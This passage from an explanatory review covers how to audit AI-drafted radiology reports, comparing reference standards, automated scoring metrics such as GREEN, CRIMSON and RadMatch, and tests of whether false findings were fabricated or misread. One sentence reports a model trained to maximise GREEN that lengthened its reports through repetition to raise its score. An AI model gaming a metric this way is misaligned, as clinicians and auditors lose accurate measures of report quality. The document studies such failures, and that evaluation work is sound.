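- Granularity: how precisely the report locates findings, and whether it gives measurements ("cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55") or descriptions ("mild cardiomegaly").
- Language: the choice of terms, the phrasing of uncertainty, and whether the report names what is absent ("no pleural effusion") or calls the area normal ("pleural spaces are clear").

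To isolate the effect of these habits, a system called ReREF rewrites a reference report to change one of them. One language model drafts the new version, and a second checks that it keeps the clinical meaning, makes the intended change and adds nothing invented. If the draft fails the check, the first model writes another, up to five drafts in total. Some reports can't be rewritten in a given way. For example, ReREF can't add measurements that the radiologist never recorded without fabricating them.

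Thirteen radiologists judged 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. Two radiologists rated each item, and a third and, if necessary, a fourth settled disagreements. The rewritten report was at least as realistic as the original in 92.7% of pairs. In 98.8%, the radiologists found no difference that would change the patient's care. That figure includes 9.4% with a minor discrepancy, such as, in the instructions' example, a small incidental finding present in only one report. Reports that would lead to the same care may therefore still differ in an audit that counts every finding.

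Jeong and colleagues then scored nine models on four collections of chest X-rays, against both the original and the rewritten references. On MIMIC-CXR, with a widely used combined score called RadCliQ, the model Libra ranked first against the original reports and CheXOne ranked third. Condensing the normal findings in the references moved CheXOne up to first and Libra down to second, although the models' drafts were the same. Across the twelve kinds of rewrite, Libra kept a statistically clear lead over CheXOne in two, tied with it in four and fell clearly behind in six.

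One chest X-ray shows how this happens. A model called CheXagent drafted a report that missed a granuloma (a small inflammatory nodule) but correctly described the pleura, the lining around the lungs, as normal. Against the original reference, the draft scored 0.833 on GREEN, which uses a language model to match findings between two reports. The score fell to 0 against the condensed reference, which described the normal pleural findings in more general terms that GREEN did not match to the draft. The high first score came from correct statements about what was absent, and whether those counted depended on the radiologist's phrasing.

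The wording of the references can also favour particular models. Another kind of rewrite merges "heart" and "mediastinal" into "cardiomediastinal", which appeared in 59.6% of MedVersa's reports on one collection and 0.7% of MedGemma's. When the references were rewritten this way, MedVersa's RadCliQ result improved and MedGemma's worsened.

Jeong and colleagues recommend references that follow the conventions of the hospital where the model will be used, since following them may be part of what makes a report good there. For comparisons between models, they suggest scoring against several equivalent references and publishing the spread of scores, which would reveal rankings that depend on style. If the original radiologist left out an enlarged heart, however, all the references would omit it too, because they are rewrites of the same report and must not add anything to it.

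### Asking several radiologists

New readings of the images can supply findings that the original report lacks. The readers need to work independently and go through a fixed list, so that "absent" means someone looked. The auditor then needs a rule for combining their answers, and the choice matters a good deal. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader detects 80% of true cases and wrongly reports the finding on 5% of the other images, and that the readers' mistakes are independent. For 1,000 images, 200 of them with the finding, the reference standard would contain:

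| Rule for calling a finding present | True cases included | False cases included |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two readers | 192 | 78 |
| At least two of three readers | 179 | 6 |
| Both of two readers | 128 | 2 |

The either-reader rule suits a search for omissions, but it would count 78 omissions against a perfect model for findings that do not exist. Requiring both readers to agree would leave many of the same gaps as the original reports. Majority voting is a reasonable compromise, and one CheXpert test set of 500 images uses the majority of five radiologists. Adjudication, in which a further reader settles disagreements, takes less work because most images need only two readings. However, real readers' mistakes are not independent, and no voting rule can recover a faint nodule that every reader overlooks.

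Radiologists agree even less when they mark errors in free text. Schwartz and colleagues asked two radiologists to count the omissions and false findings in 200 reports. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the counts varied only because the reports did, was 0.21 for a single reader and 0.35 for the average of the two. The results of an audit that relies on one radiologist's error counts therefore depend considerably on which radiologist does the counting.

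Within those limits, a panel can reveal both unreported and false findings, including omissions that the draft shares with the original report. It cannot reveal errors about findings outside its list. For example, the CheXpert readers' results for three findings cannot be used to check a draft for errors about rib fractures.

### CT and follow-up

When a draft is based on an X-ray, a CT scan from about the same time can show disease that every X-ray reader would miss, or show that a reported opacity was not there. But the auditor needs to know what the X-ray itself shows. In the study by Lim and colleagues, CT found fluid around the heart in 59 patients. Neither the radiologists' X-ray reports nor those from four of the five models mentioned any of these cases. Counting all 59 as omissions would treat limits of the X-ray as errors in the reports.

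Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, dealt with this by adding a second step. They tested a detection tool, but the method would also work for a report writer. Radiologists at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria used CT to confirm seven types of abnormality in 940 patients, then judged whether each was reasonably identifiable on the X-ray. Only visible abnormalities counted as findings the tool should have detected, which excluded nodules under 6 millimetres and traces of fluid with no visible sign on the X-ray.

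The second step again depends on the radiologists' judgment. They already knew what the CT showed, which may make a faint shadow easier to accept as visible. They also decided by consensus, so the study has no measure of how often they would have disagreed.

Timing is another difficulty, since an effusion can grow or drain between scans. Basar and colleagues allowed two days between X-ray and CT for conditions that change quickly and 14 days for the rest. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of emergency patients, set a limit of four hours. It excluded 39 of 1,075 patients for exceeding the limit, 32 because they were treated between scans, and 23 because the CT reference was missing or inadequate.

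Patients who have a CT are also unusual, because a physician had a reason to order one. In that emergency study, 74.9% of the remaining patients had at least one of the eight target conditions. Precision measured in such a group is usually higher than in routine work, where fewer patients have abnormalities.

Biopsies, operations and later scans have the same weakness to a greater degree. In the study by Basar and colleagues, one patient's routine X-ray showed a nodule, and a biopsy confirmed lung cancer. If nobody had noticed the nodule, there might have been no biopsy to confirm the cancer. Follow-up is therefore better at confirming findings that someone reported than at revealing those that everyone missed. It may still be the best evidence available for drafts based on CT scans, because there is often no more detailed scan to consult.

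### Scoring a draft without a reference report

RadRef, the method that Schwartz and colleagues developed, compares the draft with a second model's reading of the image. It can therefore score a draft before any radiologist has written a report. Its main version works in three steps:

1. A vision-language model, MedGemma-27B, answers two opposite questions about each of 69 possible findings: whether it is present, and whether the chest is free of it. Combining the answers gives a belief between 0 and 1, and a model that says yes to both ends up near 0.5. Another model writes five descriptions of the image, and the belief may not fall below the share of them that mention the finding.
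2. A language model sorts the draft's treatment of each finding into asserted, denied or unmentioned.
3. Asserting a finding earns the belief minus 0.75. Denying it earns 0.25 minus the belief. Leaving it unmentioned earns 0.

The software then weights the results by their relevance to the reason for the scan and by the strength of the belief, and divides the total by the highest possible total for that image. RadRef penalizes a false denial far more than silence. In one of their cases, the belief in a pleural effusion was 0.80. Before weighting, a draft that asserted the effusion would score 0.05, one that didn't mention it would score 0, and one that denied it would score −0.55.

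Schwartz and colleagues first tested RadRef on ReXVal by having it rank alternative reports on the same image. When it gave two reports different scores, its ranking matched the radiologists' judgment of which had fewer errors in 73.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was 70.2% for omissions alone and 69.8% for false findings. But RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of pairs, and counting ties as half right brings overall agreement down to 64.3%. GREEN, which needs a reference report, reached 73.9% on the pairs it could separate. ReXVal cannot test RadRef's main advantage because the radiologists judged errors by comparison with reference reports.

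The 200 reports that the two radiologists marked are a better test, because the radiologists worked from the X-rays. Each of 100 images had one report by a radiologist and one by a model. The researchers used Kendall's tau-b, on which 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none, to measure how well RadRef identified the report with more omissions. RadRef scored 0.295 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.47) against the average of the two radiologists, who scored 0.386 against each other. This is some evidence that RadRef detects omissions, but the agreement is too weak to settle whether a particular draft contains one.

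The result also depends heavily on the model that reads the image. With the smaller MedGemma-4B, agreement on ReXVal fell from 73.1% to 43.3%, worse than guessing. Even in the main version, 23.4% of radiologists' own reports scored below a blank report. The researchers did not have anyone check whether the radiologists' reports or the image model were wrong. RadRef also does not account for a finding's side, severity or change over time. If the model that wrote the draft resembles the model that checks it, both may miss the same pneumothorax, which would bring back the problem of shared omissions.

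### Choosing a reference standard

| Reference standard | Errors it can reveal | Errors it cannot reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One past report | Omissions of findings the radiologist stated; claims the radiologist explicitly denied | Omissions the draft and report share; whether an extra finding is false when the report is silent | Almost none |
| Several readers with adjudication | Both kinds, for every finding on the list | Errors outside the list, or on findings that all the readers misjudge | Radiologists' time |
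| CT or follow-up | Omissions of subtle disease; claims of disease that was not there | Errors in patients who had no further tests; without a second look, whether the X-ray showed the finding | Few and unusual patients |
| Reference-free scoring | Possible errors of both kinds, before any report exists | Wrong side or severity; errors the image model shares | Validation of the image model |

An auditor with a limited budget can start from past reports and pay for new readings of only some images. If the auditor chose only the images on which draft and report disagree, readers would find that Model A's 80 supposed false findings were real. They would miss the 80 findings that Model B left out, because its drafts agree with the reports on every image. Those findings are among the 880 images for which neither the draft nor the report mentions a finding. If readers also checked a random 100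 of these images, they could expect to find about nine of the omitted findings.

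## Counting and weighing the errors

An auditor can compare the draft with the reference standard and count the differences. A radiologist can do this by reading the two texts side by side, and several programs now do it automatically, most by giving both reports to a language model. The totals depend on what counts as one finding and one error, so audits with different rules can produce different totals for the same drafts.

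### Matching the findings one at a time

Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, describe a program whose rules are detailed enough for a person to follow on paper. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split both reports into single findings.
2. Match findings that concern the same abnormality in the same structure, whatever words each report uses.
3. Record each finding in the reference as stated, denied or not mentioned. Record each abnormality that appears only in the draft as a false finding.
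4. For each stated finding, check that the draft has the right location, severity and certainty.

Splitting a report into findings takes some judgment. "No pleural or pericardial effusion" contains two denials, because either could be wrong on its own. But RadMatch treats acute fractures of the left fourth to seventh ribs as one finding, as a radiologist would. An auditor who counted each rib separately would give that injury four times the weight of a pneumothorax.

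Existing methods differ in how they classify false denials. RadMatch pairs "moderate pulmonary edema" with "no pulmonary edema" and counts one error, a missed finding, whereas Schwartz and colleagues told their radiologists to count it as a false finding when a report calls an abnormal structure normal.

Applied to the invented chest X-ray, the procedure gives:

| Reference | Draft | Record | Details |
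|---|---|---|---|
| Right pleural effusion | "Right pleural effusion" | Stated | Side agrees; neither gives a size |
| Enlarged heart | "Enlarged heart" | Stated | Agree |
| Small left pneumothorax | "No pneumothorax" | Denied | Nothing to check |
| Healed rib fracture | Nothing | Not mentioned | Nothing to check |
| Nothing | "Right lower lobe opacity" | False finding | Nothing to check |
| Nothing | "Unchanged since the prior study" | Comparison without a basis | Nothing to check |

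As before, recall is 2/4 (50%) and precision is 2/3 (67%). The precision figure excludes the denial and the comparison. If the auditor instead checked every sentence in the draft, two of five would be true and precision would fall to 40%. Both calculations are legitimate, but the auditor has to state which one was used.

Findings reported with wrong details need a separate rule. If the draft had put the effusion on the left, an auditor who gives credit for any mention of an effusion would get the same results as before, while one who requires the correct side would get a recall of 1/4 and a precision of 1/3. Schwartz and colleagues had their radiologists record a wrong side, severity or position as an omission and note what was wrong, whereas RadMatch would count the misplaced effusion as one error.

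Certainty is the hardest detail to score, because "possible pneumothorax" neither confirms nor rules out the finding. RadMatch counts any hedge on an immediately life-threatening finding as an error. Other scoring software converts uncertain wording to "absent", which *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) describes as one possible rule, not a neutral fact. Under that rule, a draft that correctly reports a possible pneumothorax scores no higher than one that omits it.

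### What the automated scores count

The oldest scores compare words. According to *RadSEM* (2026), BLEU measures the precision of short word sequences and penalises brevity, while ROUGE emphasises recall. Neither accounts for clinical meaning, so a draft with "left" in place of "right" scores only slightly lower.

*CheXbert F1* compares labels. A program reads each report and assigns labels from a list of 14, made up of 13 for abnormalities and one for "No Finding". The score is the F1 of the draft's labels against the reference's:

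$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of labels in both reports, *FP* the number only in the draft and *FN* the number only in the reference. Researchers usually add up these counts over many reports. The labels don't record a side or a size, so an effusion on the wrong side counts as correct. Since only positive labels count, denying a pneumothorax is treated the same as not mentioning it.

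*RadGraph F1* replaces the fixed list with the anatomical terms and observations that a trained program extracts from each report. It can therefore cover findings outside the 14 labels, but it measures agreement on pieces of sentences. *RadCliQ* combines word overlap, CheXbert and RadGraph into one number, fitted to predict how many errors radiologists would count. In *GREEN*, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) object that this number doesn't show which errors a draft contains. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which proposes its own scoring method, makes the broader criticism that CheXbert and RadGraph scores can stay high when a report invents or misses a significant finding.

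*RadFact*, which was released with MAIRA-2, uses a language model to split both reports into phrases with one finding each. It then checks whether the reference supports each phrase in the draft, which gives precision, and whether the draft supports each phrase in the reference, which gives recall. This scores misstatements and omissions separately, but every unsupported phrase counts the same, whether it concerns a pneumothorax or a healed rib fracture.

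*GREEN* also uses a language model, which Ostmeier and colleagues trained on 100,000 comparisons made by GPT-4. The model counts matched findings and sorts errors into Yu and colleagues' six categories, marking each as clinically significant or not. The score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{m}{m + e}$$

where *m* is the number of matched findings and *e* the number of significant errors of any category. If nothing matches, the score is 0. When every error is significant and all the details are right, *e* is simply *FP* + *FN*, and GREEN puts drafts in the same order as F1.

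*CRIMSON*, by Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), gives each abnormal finding a weight:

| Category | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate pleural effusion |
| Not actionable, but worth recording | 0.25 | Correctly positioned device |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Degenerative changes in the spine |

The basic score is

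$$S = \frac{C - E_{\text{false}}}{W_{\text{ref}}}$$

*C* is the credit for matched findings, *E*<sub>false</sub> is the total weight of the false findings, and *W*<sub>ref</sub> is the total weight of the findings in the reference. A matched finding of weight *w* earns *w* if its details are right and *w*²/(*w* + *p*) otherwise, where *p* is 0.5 for each clinically significant mistake. If the result is negative, a further formula keeps it above −1. If no finding in the reference has any weight, a draft without weighted false findings scores 1.

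Under this formula, a draft that only omits findings can't score below 0, the score of a report that calls everything normal, but a draft with enough false findings can. Wrong details also lose a smaller share of the credit when the finding is urgent. A pneumothorax reported on the wrong side keeps two-thirds of its credit, while a nodule on the wrong side keeps half, even though a physician who acts on the pneumothorax error could put a chest drain into the healthy side.

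CRIMSON ignores normal statements, so it treats a report that wrongly denies a finding the same as one that doesn't mention it. It also can't detect when a report doesn't answer the referring physician's question. Corbière and colleagues give the example of a CT scan ordered to rule out a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. If the reference contains "no pulmonary embolism" and the draft doesn't mention embolism, RadMatch records a critical omission, even though the image shows no clot.

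RadMatch sorts findings into critical, urgent, notable and routine, and counts an error as significant unless it concerns a routine finding. Its main result is a count:

$$\text{sER} = \text{sFN} + \text{sFP}$$

Here sFN is the number of significant findings that the draft misses or gets seriously wrong, and sFP is the number of significant claims that the reference doesn't support. An abnormality the reference doesn't mention counts as absent, though not all other checkers follow this convention.

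The next table scores the invented draft using the metrics that a person can work out by hand. It assumes the pneumothorax is urgent, the effusion, heart and opacity are actionable but not urgent, and the healed fracture is benign.

| Score | Result for the invented draft |
|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | 0.57 |
| RadFact, with each sentence as one phrase | Precision 40%, recall 50% |
| GREEN | 0.50, or 0.40 if the invented comparison is significant |
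| CRIMSON | 0.25, or 0 if the comparison is a significant mistake about both the effusion and the heart |
| RadMatch | 2 significant errors: 1 missed, 1 unsupported |

### A draft that omits and a draft that invents

Consider a new patient whose X-ray shows a right pleural effusion and a left pneumothorax, and two drafts. Draft A reads: "Right pleural effusion." Draft B reads: "Right pleural effusion. Left pneumothorax. Right lower lobe opacity. Acute left rib fracture." Draft A omits the pneumothorax. Draft B includes both real findings and adds two false ones. With a weight of 1 for the pneumothorax and 0.5 for everything else, the scores are:

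| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 50% |
| Recall | 50% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GREEN | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CRIMSON | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| RadMatch, missed + unsupported | 1 + 0 | 0 + 2 |

F1, GREEN and CRIMSON don't distinguish between the two drafts, although the drafts would lead to very different care. A physician with Draft A might send home a patient whose lung is collapsing. A physician with Draft B would know about the pneumothorax, but might prescribe antibiotics for a pneumonia that doesn't exist. Even weighting the errors by severity doesn't help, because Draft A's one large omission weighs as much as Draft B's two smaller fabrications combined.

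RadMatch's total does differ, and it favours Draft A, which has one error to Draft B's two. Only the split into missed and unsupported findings shows what kind of problem each draft has. A score based on recall alone would favour Draft B and could never penalise an invented finding. *RadSEM* describes a medical benchmark design of this kind, which checks how many preset key points a report covers, sometimes alongside a language model's general assessment.

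### How well the scorers agree with radiologists

Researchers test a scorer by checking whether it ranks draft reports as radiologists do, usually on the ReXVal dataset. The drafts in ReXVal are radiologists' reports on other patients, so their errors are real sentences written about a different image. Six radiologists counted the errors and often disagreed. Corbière and colleagues calculated that the radiologists found an average of 1.17 significant errors per report, and Ostmeier and colleagues found that the counts of any two radiologists differed by 0.83 on average.

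On ReXVal, Ostmeier and colleagues measured an agreement (Kendall's tau) of 0.63 between GREEN and the radiologists' total error counts. A simple count of the errors GREEN's model found agreed more closely, at 0.79, which is near the 0.81 among the radiologists. Dividing by matched findings evidently loses information about the number of errors. RadMatch also reached 0.79.

These figures look less impressive given that Corbière and colleagues got 0.59 by ranking the same drafts by word count. On RadEvalExpert, a set of 624 drafts written by three report generators, word count reached 0.24 against the significant errors radiologists identified, compared with 0.23 for CRIMSON, 0.19 for GREEN and 0.52 for RadMatch. High agreement on ReXVal is therefore weak evidence that a scorer recognises errors, since part of that agreement can come from length.

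Making a report longer can also raise its score. When Corbière and colleagues repeated the text of each ReXVal draft, the average GREEN score rose by 0.08, while RadMatch's error count hardly changed. They also cite work in which a model trained to maximise GREEN produced reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition.

*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model scorers on reports from nine types of imaging as well as on chest X-rays. On the mixed collection, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, GREEN's agreement with radiologists was 0.42 and CRIMSON's was 0.22. CRIMSON had done better than GREEN in tests by its developers, Baharoon and colleagues, but they had designed its rules for chest X-rays and wrote that other scans would need new ones. Bologna and colleagues' own method,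 VERT, which asks the model directly for an overall score, reached 0.45.

The best scorer also depended on the radiologists' task. When they counted errors in chest X-ray reports, the sum of GREEN's error counts agreed with them better than the GREEN score did (0.56 against 0.33). When they rated overall quality from 0 to 5, the score agreed with them better than the sum (0.42 against 0.20). An auditor who wants to know how many findings a model leaves out should therefore prefer a scorer that researchers have tested against radiologists' error counts.

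### Are omissions harder for a scorer to count?

An audit that compares omissions with false findings needs a scorer that counts both equally well. To test whether scorers do, Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 put one, two or three errors of a single kind into reference reports. One set contained 2,064 false findings and the other 2,130 omissions. All the scoring methods found most of the false findings, but they undercounted omissions when a report was missing more than one finding. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, agreement with the true number was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for omissions.

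The gap may not carry over fully to real drafts. On chest X-ray reports with errors marked by radiologists, the scorers agreed with the radiologists about equally well on both kinds of error, at 0.52 to 0.59. But most of the scorers overestimated the number of errors in reports with fewer than six and underestimated it in reports with more. Scorers are therefore most likely to undercount omissions in drafts that leave out many findings, so an auditor should check a sample of those drafts by hand.

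Corbière and colleagues tested RadMatch's counts of missed and unsupported findings separately. On ReXVal, agreement was 0.73 for missed findings alone, 0.50 for unsupported findings alone, and 0.79 for both together. On their own collection of CT reports, where radiologists had logged far more false findings than omissions, the unsupported findings were more informative than the missed ones. A scorer that detects omissions poorly could therefore do well on a benchmark with few of them.

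Radiologists also checked RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies and confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. They saw each decision before judging it, so these percentages are probably higher than the agreement with someone who had read the reports independently. The radiologists agreed less often with the severity ratings. Of 100 errors that RadMatch classified as significant, they kept 75 as significant, lowered 21 to insignificant and decided that 4 were not errors.

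### Telling a serious error from a harmless difference

*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested severity judgments directly, using ReEvalMed, a benchmark of 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. In half of the pairs, the second report contains a clinically significant error, and in the other half it differs only in ways that wouldn't affect care. A useful scorer has to flag the reports with significant errors and accept the others.

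| Scorer | Significant errors flagged | Harmless differences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| CheXbert | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1, asked to list and grade errors | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to list and grade errors | 91.5% | 84.0% |

The first four scorers produce a number, so Lu and colleagues had to choose a cut-off below which a pair counted as containing a significant error. They chose the one that gave the best balance on the test pairs themselves, which makes these four look better than they should. BLEU still did much worse than guessing, probably because a dangerous error can change one word, while a harmless rewording can change most of a sentence.

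GPT-5.1 flagged nearly every real error but also more than half of the harmless differences. Five of the other seven language models had a similar bias, accepting at most 64% of the harmless differences while flagging at least 94% of the serious errors. An auditor who used one of these models would overstate the number of significant errors, especially when auditing a model whose style differs from the reference's. When the errors were graded in a separate step, GPT-5.1 improved and accepted 69.5% of the harmless differences, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 84.0% to 51.0%.

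Lu and colleagues then trained two small models on 4,000 pairs of reports, half with significant errors and half with harmless changes. The better balanced model, based on MedGemma, flagged 75.5% of the errors and accepted 80.0% of the harmless changes, which almost matched CRIMSON's performance.

### Why 71% of the false findings were harmless in one test

Radiologists disagree about how severe errors are. Corbière and colleagues built the MetricEval-BodyCT collection from 100 chest and abdominal CT reports. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite each report three times and insert zero to seven clinically significant errors. Two of four radiologists then compared each of the 300 rewritten reports with its original, without knowing which errors the model had inserted.

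The radiologists logged 1,582 errors, counting both readings. False findings made up 57% and omissions 9%. Under the plan, they were supposed to log only significant errors, but they graded 71% of the false findings insignificant. The two readers' rankings agreed at 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for significant errors.

Only 29% of all the logged errors were significant, so the other kinds of error, taken together, were insignificant about as often as the false findings. The study therefore doesn't support the conclusion that false findings are usually harmless. The insignificant proportion also fell as the model inserted more errors, from 83% in reports with one or two to 74% in those with three or four and 65% in those with five to seven.

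The mix of errors also depended on the design. Normal studies got extra findings instead of omissions, since a normal report has no abnormality to remove. A language model that edits a report without the image may also add different findings than a report generator does. For instance, Corbière and colleagues found that in one collection, the CT model Merlin reported a hysterectomy in 86% of studies whose reference described a prostate. A percentage from inserted errors can be used to test a scorer, but it can't show how often a report generator's own fabricated findings are harmless.

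### What makes an error clinically significant

An error is clinically significant if it could change the patient's care. This depends mainly on the abnormality, but also on the patient. Under CRIMSON's rules, calcium in the aorta is expected in a 75-year-old but may need attention in a 25-year-old. The reason for the scan matters too, as the missing answer about pulmonary embolism shows.

A wrong detail is significant if the mistake crosses a threshold for action. Baharoon and colleagues treat writing "small" instead of "large" as a significant error and "small" instead of "tiny" as a negligible one. They allow measurements to differ by up to 2 millimetres for lung nodules under 6 millimetres, and by up to 4 millimetres for larger nodules.

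The severity of a finding and the action that follows from it matter more than the type of error, so these considerations do not make omissions worse than false findings in general, or the reverse. Omitting a tension pneumothorax can kill the patient, but omitting a healed rib fracture usually changes nothing. Similarly, an invented pneumothorax could lead to an unnecessary chest drain, whereas an invented harmless cyst may only lengthen the report.

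Any single score still has to set an exchange rate between the two, and the rate can decide the result. Corbière and colleagues scored 41 combinations of CT model and dataset, and compared each with a fixed report that describes everything as normal. They then varied the weight *w* of an unsupported finding relative to a missed one:

| Weight of an unsupported finding | Combinations that beat the normal report |
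|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |

If a missed finding is weighted as four times as bad as an invented one, 13 of these combinations are better than an all-normal report, but only two are better if the errors are weighted equally. Measurement can't settle which weight is right, because that depends on how a hospital uses the drafts and which harms it most wants to avoid.

### Reporting the counts

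An audit can avoid hiding this choice by publishing the counts before any weighting. *Beyond Report Imitation* goes part of the way for ultrasound. Its scoring method gives key findings three times the weight of optional ones, and reports separate scores for missed, wrong and unsupported findings as well as a combined score. A table of plain counts is easier to check. For the invented chest X-ray, it would be:

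| Type of error | Urgent | Could change care, not urgent | No effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported, with a false denial | 1 (pneumothorax) | 0 | 0 |
| Unreported, with silence | 0 | 0 | 1 (healed rib fracture) |
| False finding | 0 | 1 (opacity) | 0 |
| Wrong detail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison without a basis | 0 | 1 ("unchanged") | 0 |

The comparison belongs in the middle column because a physician who reads that the effusion is unchanged may not look for a new cause, though another auditor could reasonably disagree. Two radiologists could grade severity independently, and publishing how often they differ would show how much the columns depend on the grader. The row totals should be more stable, since radiologists agree more often on whether an error exists than on whether it matters.

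The table also needs denominators. In this example, the image shows four findings and the draft states three. An audit of many drafts should give both totals for each severity level. Without them, a model that writes almost nothing would look good because it would have few false findings, and readers couldn't tell how many urgent findings the images showed.

If a program did the counting, the audit should name the program, its version and the language model behind it. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch on the same ReXVal drafts with several strong language models. The models' rankings agreed with the radiologists' about equally well, but the average number of errors per draft ranged from 1.40 to 1.62. With the small MedGemma 1.5 4B model, RadMatch counted 10.97 errors per CT report, compared with 2.18 for its usual model, mainly because the small model often failed at matching. A hospital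 that changed the language model between two audits could mistake such a difference for a change in the drafts.

The name for each count should also match the evidence. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* uses "automated report-label discordance" instead of "hallucination" for differences between labels extracted from two reports, because nobody had checked the images. The phrase is clumsy, but the same caution is warranted for a row labelled "false findings" that rests on one radiologist's past report.

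## Testing whether a false finding was fabricated or misread

The cause of the false finding "Right lower lobe opacity" in the invented draft is still unknown. The model may have misread the upper edge of the effusion, or it may have fabricated the opacity from learned patterns of wording.

Other statements, such as "Unchanged since the prior study", depend on information the model never received. A draft might say "Findings discussed with the referring physician by telephone", because radiologists record such calls in their reports. If the model receives only an image, its input doesn't show whether anyone made the call, and the sentence is dangerous if staff believe that someone has already passed on an urgent result.

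The draft's wording doesn't show whether a false finding was fabricated or misread. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that even when a model has an image, its output alone doesn't reveal whether it relied on text instead. The auditor has to change the model's input, or ask it for more output, and check whether the statement changes. Many of the experiments below used yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Answers to these are easier to score than reports, and the rates may not apply to draft reports.

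### Replacing the image

The auditor reruns the model with the same instructions and a different image, one that shows nothing like an opacity. If the new draft still mentions the opacity, the model can produce that finding without the original X-ray, so it was probably fabricated. If the new draft doesn't mention it, the finding probably depended on something in the original image.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran this test on eight systems, two of which received only the question. They kept each question the same but replaced the X-ray with another patient's, once so that the correct answer stayed the same and once so that it reversed. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed. An ideal system would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second.

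| System | New image, same correct answer | New image, opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| RAD-DINO, a classifier that receives only the image | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the swap changed the correct answer, so they depended on the image but not on the finding. The other four systems used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the new image contradicted them. They also changed roughly a fifth to a quarter of their answers when the correct answer stayed the same. A single swap is therefore weak evidence about a single statement. Trying many replacement images and counting how often the statement appears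 gives better evidence.

A text-only version of MedGemma scored 91.8% on 452 questions about findings that were always present, higher than any of the vision-language models that used the X-ray, so accuracy would not have revealed which systems used the image.

The choice of replacement image can decide the result. If the auditor swaps in a healthy chest, the model will probably stop writing "effusion", and it may then stop reporting the opacity because the word that prompted it is gone. A fabricated finding would then look misread. Using images of other patients with an effusion but no opacity avoids that problem, but if the model regularly misreads the edges of effusions, it will still report the opacity, and a misread finding will look fabricated. An auditor who can see the model's token probabilities can run a cleaner test by holding the preceding words fixed and giving the model a normal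 image along with "Right pleural effusion. Enlarged heart." If "Right lower lobe opacity" is then about as probable as it was with the original image, the preceding words alone are enough to produce it.

A test with a blank image is harder to interpret, because a false finding would disappear whatever had caused it. When Lotfinia and colleagues substituted random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that used the image never answered "yes" when asked whether a finding was present. Gemma usually declined to answer when shown the cat, often replying "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

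Other models do the opposite and describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about images that they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, 200 times for each of five image types, and diseases together outnumbered normal results and refusals. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that this happens because training data never include missing or mismatched images, so a model fills the gap with the images its training makes likely, and images tend to enter a collection because they show something noteworthy. A finding that still appears without the image may therefore come from this gap-filling, but the model may have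 produced the original draft in a different way.

### How much of a score comes from the scans

Patel and Liu (2026), in *BrainDiff*, applied the replacement test to whole reports. Their model receives two brain MRI studies of one patient, taken at different times, and the report on the earlier study. It then writes a report on what has changed. They scored its output for 1,444 pairs of studies with a version of RadGraph F1, varying whether the model had the earlier report and whose scans it had:

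| | Patient's own scans | Another patient's scans |
|---|---|---|
| With the earlier report | 0.3837 | 0.3450 |
| Without the earlier report | 0.2600 | 0.2057 |

They divided the highest score, 0.3837, into three parts:

- The *metric floor* accounts for 64% (0.2471). This is the score that one patient's reference report gets when compared with another patient's, because brain MRI reports have so much in common.
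- The earlier report accounts for 26% (0.0979), the amount by which the model beats the floor with the wrong scans.
- The patient's own scans account for 10% (0.0387), the further gain from having the right ones.

These are shares of a score, so they don't mean that the model fabricated 90% of its sentences. They also depend on the order of subtraction, since the right scans added 0.0544 without the earlier report and 0.0387 with it. The reference reports probably favour the text too, because a language model, GPT-5.4, wrote them from the radiologists' reports on both studies. The image encoder also preserved information about change poorly, so the scans might have contributed little even if the model had used them fully. Still, a good score on this task is weak evidence that a statement such as "the lesion has grown" came from the scans.

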